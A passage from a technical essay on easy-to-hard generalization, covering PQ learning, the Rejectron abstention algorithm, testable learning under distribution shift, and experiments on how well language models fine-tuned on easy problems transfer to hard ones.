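In arithmetic, a program can compute the correct labels for hard problems. If the labels come from the supervisor who is wrong on a fixed 30% of hard questions, ten labels have a 97% chance of eliminating the correct rule, which the learner might otherwise have chosen.

A few careful labels can then be more useful than many quick ones. Suppose a panel of experts spends long enough on each question to get only 5% wrong, and the supervisor also gets all of those wrong. The true rule disagrees with 5% of the panel's labels and the supervisor's rule disagrees with 25%, so the true rule will nearly always fit a sample of 50 labels better. But a rule that reproduces the panel's mistakes would fit even better, so the panel reduces the problem without eliminating it.

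Models can also label hard problems themselves. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes models that train on their own answers to progressively harder problems, but these models rely on an outside verifier to filter out wrong answers.

### Abstaining when the data do not determine the answer

If the data leave the answer to a hard problem open, the learner can decline to give one. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their version of this *PQ learning*, after their symbols for the source and target distributions. The learner receives labeled easy problems and unlabeled hard ones. It returns a rule h and a set A of problems that it is willing to answer, and must keep two probabilities small:

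Pr_T[x is in A and h(x) ≠ f(x)] and Pr_S[x is not in A].

The first is the rate of wrong answers on the target, and the second is the rate of abstentions on the source. The second condition prevents the learner from succeeding by always abstaining.

A limit on abstentions on the target would be more useful, but no learner can guarantee one in general. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example in which each rule in H divides the plane with a line through the origin. The source produces only a point u and its opposite −u. The target also produces v and −v, which lie in another direction. The labels at u and −u give no information about the labels at v and −v, so the learner has to abstain on both. If v and −v made up 99% of the target, the learner would have to abstain on 99% of it.

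Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, works as follows.

1. Train a rule h on the easy labels.
2. Search H for a rule that agrees with h on every easy training problem and disagrees with it on as many hard ones as possible.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining problems until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the hard sample.

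If the true rule is in H, it is always one of the candidates in step 2, so the algorithm cannot stop while h answers more than a fraction ε of the hard sample incorrectly. The algorithm never abstains on an easy training problem, so it rarely abstains on new easy problems from the same distribution. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the hard sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

With n labeled easy problems, n unlabeled hard ones and VC dimension d, set

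ε* = √[8d ln(2n)/n] + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error rate on the target is at most 2ε* and its abstention rate on the source is at most ε*. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, these limits are about 20% and 10% with 100,000 problems of each kind, and 2.3% and 1.2% with 10 million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the sum of the two rates cannot in general shrink faster than √(d/n). With noisy labels, if the best rule is wrong on a share η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee a sum much below √η, which is 10% for η = 1%.

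### Why disjoint supports can force the learner to abstain

A PQ learner's abstention rate on the target is at most its rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If easy and hard problems don't overlap, this distance is 1, so the learner can abstain on every hard problem and still meet the guarantee. Whether it must do so depends on the hypothesis class H and the labels on the easy problems.

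In the threshold example, easy problems lie between 0 and 1 and hard ones between 1 and 2. Rejectron answers every hard problem correctly if the true threshold is 0.5 and it has enough easy labels. If the true threshold is 1.5, Rejectron abstains on nearly all the hard problems.

A neural network that can tell easy problems from hard ones can usually also represent a rule that fits the easy labels but disagrees with h on every hard problem, so Rejectron abstains on all the hard problems. To answer any of them, the learner has to exclude such rules beforehand, which again requires an assumption about the true rule.

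Abstention is more useful when only a few plausible rules remain. If the only rules that fit the easy labels are the true one and the supervisor's, Rejectron abstains on the 30% of hard questions where the two disagree and correctly answers the other 70%. People could then focus on the questions it left unanswered.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of a related algorithm on handwritten letters, training it only on lower-case letters and testing it on a mix of lower- and upper-case ones. It was accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it declined to classify were capitals. That is sensible, but if capitals correspond to hard problems, the problems it declined were mostly hard ones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the same approach to models that learn by imitating demonstrations, and likewise concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shifts requires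 either structural assumptions or the option to abstain.

### Testing the whole hard set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) replaces the decisions about single problems with one decision about the whole test set. The learner uses the same data as in PQ learning and either *accepts* the test set and returns a rule, or *rejects* it and returns nothing. With high probability, any rule it returns must have risk at most ε on T, and the learner must accept if easy and hard problems have the same distribution.

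The first condition makes acceptance meaningful for any target distribution, as long as the true rule is in H. If no rule in H is perfect, the guaranteed error also includes a multiple of the joint error λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. So even after acceptance, the hard problems may need a method that H lacks.

One of their tests measures how many hard problems have answers that the easy labels leave uncertain. Suppose the easy labels show that a threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51. They then determine the answer to every problem outside that interval, so the learner only has to count the hard problems inside it. If the hard problems are uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, 20% of them fall inside, and a learner with a 5% error target rejects. If they are uniform between 1 and 2, none fall inside, so the learner can accept even though the easy and hard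 supports are disjoint.

Another test compares simple statistics of the two samples, such as the means and mean squares of the features. It would reject the hard problems between 1 and 2, because their mean is 1.5 and the easy problems' mean is 0.5. Both tests are valid, since the definition requires acceptance only when the distributions are the same. A rejection may therefore mean that the model would fail, or only that the hard problems look different, as they usually do under a difficulty shift.

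Later work makes the tests less sensitive to harmless differences. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that earlier tests could reject even when the total variation distance was far below ε. Their tests accept distances up to about ε. This helps when a few unusual problems get into a test set, but not when the distance is close to 1.

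The localized tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues are more promising for difficulty shifts. They compare the trained model only with a *neighborhood* of rules, which training guarantees will include the true one, and check whether any of these rules disagrees with the model much more often on T than on S. For some classes, such as regions bounded by several planes, the tests must accept a wide range of target distributions, including some far from the source. For these classes, the test mainly checks that not too many hard problems lie close to the model's decision boundary. But the guarantee that the neighborhood includes the true rule requires strong assumptions, such as normally distributed training inputs. The test would also tend to reject hard problems that are borderline cases.

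### Recent extensions

These methods are beginning to cover neural networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient tests for regression, including with one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks. Its guarantees still require a well-behaved training distribution.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that such assumptions are necessary for efficiency. Without them, any learner that tests whole sets can be efficiently converted into a PQ learner, and PQ learning is believed to be computationally hard even for linear rules. The conversion works because a learner that rejects a set has found some difference between easy and hard problems. It divides the inputs into regions and abstains in those that contain almost only target problems. The paper also gives an efficient PQ learner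 for linear rules that can request labels for problems it chooses within the training support. People could provide those labels under a difficulty shift, but the learner may still have to abstain on most hard problems.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the guarantee that comes with acceptance. For a trained rule h, let

M = max {Pr_T[h ≠ g] − R_S(g)} over all g in H.

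If M is small, no rule in H disagrees with h on hard problems much more often than it is wrong on easy ones. M can be estimated from easy labels and unlabeled hard problems, and it satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ M + λ.

To see why, let h* again be the rule that achieves λ. By the definition of M, the disagreement between h and h* on hard problems is at most M + R_S(h*). Adding R_T(h*) shows that the risk of h on hard problems is at most M + λ. The earlier guarantee also included the lowest source risk in H. If the two distributions are identical and the best rule is wrong on 10% of problems, the new guarantee is 20% plus a small error, compared with 30% before.

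The λ in the bound still can't be estimated without hard labels. The two-rule argument also applies to M. If two rules fit the easy labels perfectly and give opposite answers to every hard problem, M is at least 1/2 for any h, and a learner that flips a coin on each hard problem achieves exactly 1/2.

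## What experiments on language models say about these assumptions

The theory is difficult to apply to a language model because nobody knows the model's source distribution. Developers *pretrain* the model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples. When researchers train a model on easy problems, only the fine-tuning set is restricted to easy problems. The pretraining text probably includes textbooks, exam solutions and math forums, so the model may already have seen many hard problems with their answers.

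Suppose we fine-tune a model on sums of up to three digits and test it on five-digit sums. If the pretraining text contains some five-digit sums, the training and test distributions overlap. To find out how much, we would have to search all that text, which is often not public, and recognize the same problem in different wordings. Hase and colleagues say they could not check whether their models had trained on the test questions, and one of them, Qwen-72B, seems to have trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. Kordi and colleagues also could not rule out exposure to test questions.

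A model fine-tuned on easy problems may therefore score well on hard ones either because fine-tuning draws out an ability acquired in pretraining or because the model extrapolates a rule from the easy examples. If fine-tuning only draws out existing ability, it helps only with hard problems that the pretrained model can already solve in some sense. The pretraining text contains no answer to a problem that nobody has solved, although it may contain all the methods needed to solve it.

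### Ten easy examples

Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, mainly using Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion parameters. They tried three methods: putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, training a linear classifier on the model's internal features, and training a small set of added weights. The last two used 160 examples. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

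share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

The three terms are the accuracies on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without any examples. The table gives the results when the examples are given in the prompt.

| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Share recovered | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
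| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% | ±20 points |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA | Facts to combine | 72% | ±93 points |
| GSM8k | Steps in the solution | 79% | ±60 points |

In 2024 this was a surprisingly strong result, but only the ARC figure for school grade is precise. The other figures have wide error margins, partly because there was often little to recover. Over all ARC questions, for instance, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy only from 86% to 92%. The data for MMLU and StrategyQA are compatible with no recovery.

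The success of such short prompts is hard to explain as extrapolation. By the counting argument for finite classes, ten examples can rule out every rule with a risk above 30%, with 95% confidence, only if H contains a single rule. Pretraining must therefore have determined the rule almost entirely. On GSM8k, eight worked examples raised accuracy from 5% to 56%, and eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic. Hase and colleagues also conclude that easy data draw out existing knowledge, perhaps because the model represents whether a statement is true in the same way at every difficulty. When they tried trivially simple questions in the same format, they found that accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as on their format.

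The study supports the assumption that one rule, as the model represents it, works for both easy and hard questions. It cannot test what happens without overlap. It does address label quality, since training on easy data gave better results on hard MMLU questions than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But an error rate alone does not capture a supervisor's systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to copy.

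### More evidence for drawing out ability

If training mainly draws out existing ability, the choice of training problems should matter little. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested this for *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model scores them token by token. They compared students trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it never solved, and a random 25,000. The students reached nearly the same accuracy on six math benchmarks. Even training on grade-school problems produced over 80% of the usual gain.

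Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher passes on a way of reasoning rather than answers to particular problems. But the method worked best when both models came from the same base model, and the teachers were usually better than the students at hard problems. A supervisor who can label only easy problems has no teacher with that advantage.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found something similar with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for each correct final answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, raised its test accuracy from 68.8% to 74.0%. Training on a tenth of those problems gave 73.6%, and training on the test problems themselves gave 74.0%. They take this as a sign that the benchmark can no longer measure generalization. One would also expect these results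 if the training only made the model use its existing abilities more reliably.

They then changed the rules in some problems, for example by defining average speed as time divided by distance. The model's accuracy was 41.2% on the changed problems, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones. In the cases they describe, it used the familiar rule instead of the new one. Some of the changed problems may have been harder, but the result suggests that much of the model's success depends on rules it learned in pretraining.

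### Judging hard solutions after training on easy ones

Recognizing a correct solution is often easier than finding one, so the ability to judge solutions might transfer better to harder problems than the ability to write them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained *reward models*, which score solutions, on MATH problems of levels 1 to 3. It then used them to score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5, for which the training data included questions but no answers.

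One way to use the scores is *weighted voting*, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem and the answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins. Weighted voting consistently beat a majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of the problems right across all levels. A majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%, though some of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions.

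The scores can also serve as rewards for further training. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on questions of all levels, using two sets of worked solutions for the initial fine-tuning.

| Worked solutions (levels 1 to 3) | Easy accuracy before and after | Hard accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

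The test set contains about 260 hard problems, so the gains on them amount to only about seven more solved problems in the first row and three in the second. With MetaMath, a different training algorithm reached the same 16.0% using only easy questions, but fell to 10.7% when hard ones were added.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. They trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs. This raised the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved completely from 6.0% to 10.7%. The 34-billion-parameter model also solved three of 100 competition problems, compared with one when it wrote a single program.

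These results mainly concern the assumption of a shared rule. The same algebra mistake is wrong at any level of difficulty, so a model that judges individual steps may find many steps in a hard solution that are like those in easy solutions. That would be a kind of overlap, but the base models had already trained on a lot of mathematics, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of overlap with the pretraining data. The experiment also used some hard labels, because the team chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 problems from all five levels.

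### Transfer between ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using the ten bins they had built with item response theory for each of six benchmarks. The benchmarks were ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (exam questions), BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). They took seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each bin, and tested that copy on the other nine bins. They reported the change in accuracy compared with the same model before fine-tuning.

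Fine-tuning helped most on difficulty bins next to the training bin. The gains shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and with a large enough gap the fine-tuned model was sometimes worse than the original. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins, but their accuracy fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range onward. Transfer from hard to easy was no more reliable, and training on the hardest BBH questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. On ARC, fine-tuning on any bin changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly did not. Larger models were more accurate overall but did not transfer better.

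Wrong labels probably do not explain these failures. In the hardest GSM8K bin, the researchers found only five mislabeled questions, less than 4% of the bin, and they saw no systematic errors in the other datasets. The questions within a benchmark also presumably follow the same rules at every difficulty. So mostly correct labels and shared rules were not enough for reliable transfer.

The study cannot test overlap directly, but its measure of difficulty may be related to overlap. Questions that many models memorized in pretraining look easy because many models answer them correctly. The hardest bins may therefore contain more questions that pretraining covered poorly. If so, splitting questions by this measure comes closer to a real lack of overlap than splitting them by school grade.

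### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated transfer, partly because human measures of difficulty group questions that are easy for models with questions that are hard for them. This is plausible when difficulty is measured by school grade. But Hase and colleagues also used a measure based on how badly smaller models predicted the answers, and easy data still recovered most of the gap, so the measure of difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

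The size of the difficulty gap probably matters too. Hase and colleagues mostly compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, or used similarly broad groups, while ten bins allow a comparison between the easiest and hardest tenths. Transfer was also weaker when they widened the difficulty gap. For college science and math questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

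The baselines may be even more important. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 52% after training on hard data and 51.5% after training on easy data. Hase and colleagues would correctly report that easy data recovered 75% of the gap, and Kordi and colleagues would correctly report a gain of 1.5 points. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any bin, so there may have been no gap to recover. They also left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, because the training and test questions were the same, so we cannot calculate the share recovered.

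The studies also used different kinds of models. Llama-2-70b was a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and ten examples could draw out a lot of unused ability. All seven models in the later study had already had this training. If fine-tuning works mainly by drawing out ability, such models have less to gain from it.

Fine-tuning can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bare questions and answers from GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 88% to 20%. Kordi and colleagues saw large drops on MATH when they used the dataset's own solutions, and replaced them with solutions written by the models. Some of their negative results on other benchmarks may have a similar cause, but this would not explain why accuracy fell further as the difficulty gap grew. I expect that pattern to remain with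 a better baseline.

### Training on one level at a time

Reinforcement learning avoids this harm because the model trains on its own solutions. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate MATH problems from level 1 to level 5, then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two Qwen models on each level. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on level 5 problems in a larger set and in a small balanced test.

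| Training level | 7B model, larger set | 3B model, larger set | 7B model, small test | 3B model, small test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 43.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 64.0% (same problems) | 46.5% (same problems) | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones but not the reverse. They note that on the small test, the 3B model trained on level 1 solves 97.5% of level 1 problems but only 32.5% of level 5 problems. However, the untrained model solves only 22.5% of the level 5 problems, so training on level 1 helped. By Hase and colleagues' formula, training on level 1 recovered 40% of the gap, and training on level 3 recovered 90%.

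Both readings are uncertain. Scores on the small test move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so the improvement from 22.5% to 32.5% is a difference of four correct answers. The team also used this test to choose which version of each model to keep. On the larger set, the 7B model improved more when the training level was closer to level 5, which is consistent with the ten-bin study. The 3B model improved only when it trained on the test problems.

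Adding hard problems to the training data can reduce accuracy. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.0% of level 4 MATH problems right after reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, but 24.9% after training on all five levels. This is probably because the method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

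The rewards in these experiments came from correct answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about unreliable labels. They also cannot test overlap, because MATH has been public since 2021 and the models may have seen its problems in pretraining.

### Larger problems and new formats

Memorized answers are less likely when a program generates the puzzles. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three rotations could also solve some scrambled with four or five. The model may have extrapolated a rule, but one correct move turns a four-rotation cube into a three-rotation one, so most of the solution goes through positions like those in its training.

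*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares transfer to larger problems with transfer to new formats. The main task is to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. To mow a lawn, for example, one gets out the mower (5 minutes), checks the gas (5) and the parts (15) at the same time, starts the mower (5) and mows (60). The answer is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

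The same problem can appear as English text, as a graph of which steps come before which, or as input to a Python program. The team trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one format and tested them on all three. They also trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones in the same format.

All of the four training methods except fine-tuning on answers without any reasoning improved accuracy on larger problems. Transfer between formats was much worse, and often close to zero or negative. A small model trained only on graphs tended to answer the English problems by adding up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn.

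The correct procedure is the same in every format and a program can compute every answer, so a shared rule and reliable labels are guaranteed. The formats differ in how the problem looks to the model, as with the extra leading zeros that made Shintani's adding model fail. A shared rule is not enough if the model does not recognize that it applies. The comparison does not show that a change of format is always a bigger shift than a change of size, because the two have no common unit. It also cannot show which formats and sizes were in the models' pretraining data.

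Training in both formats helped only when the graphs came first. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English problems got 78.2% of the English test problems right, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on English alone. In the reverse order, it got 43.1%. However, the English training problems covered the full range of sizes, so Lin and colleagues' result does not show whether easy English problems would have been enough.
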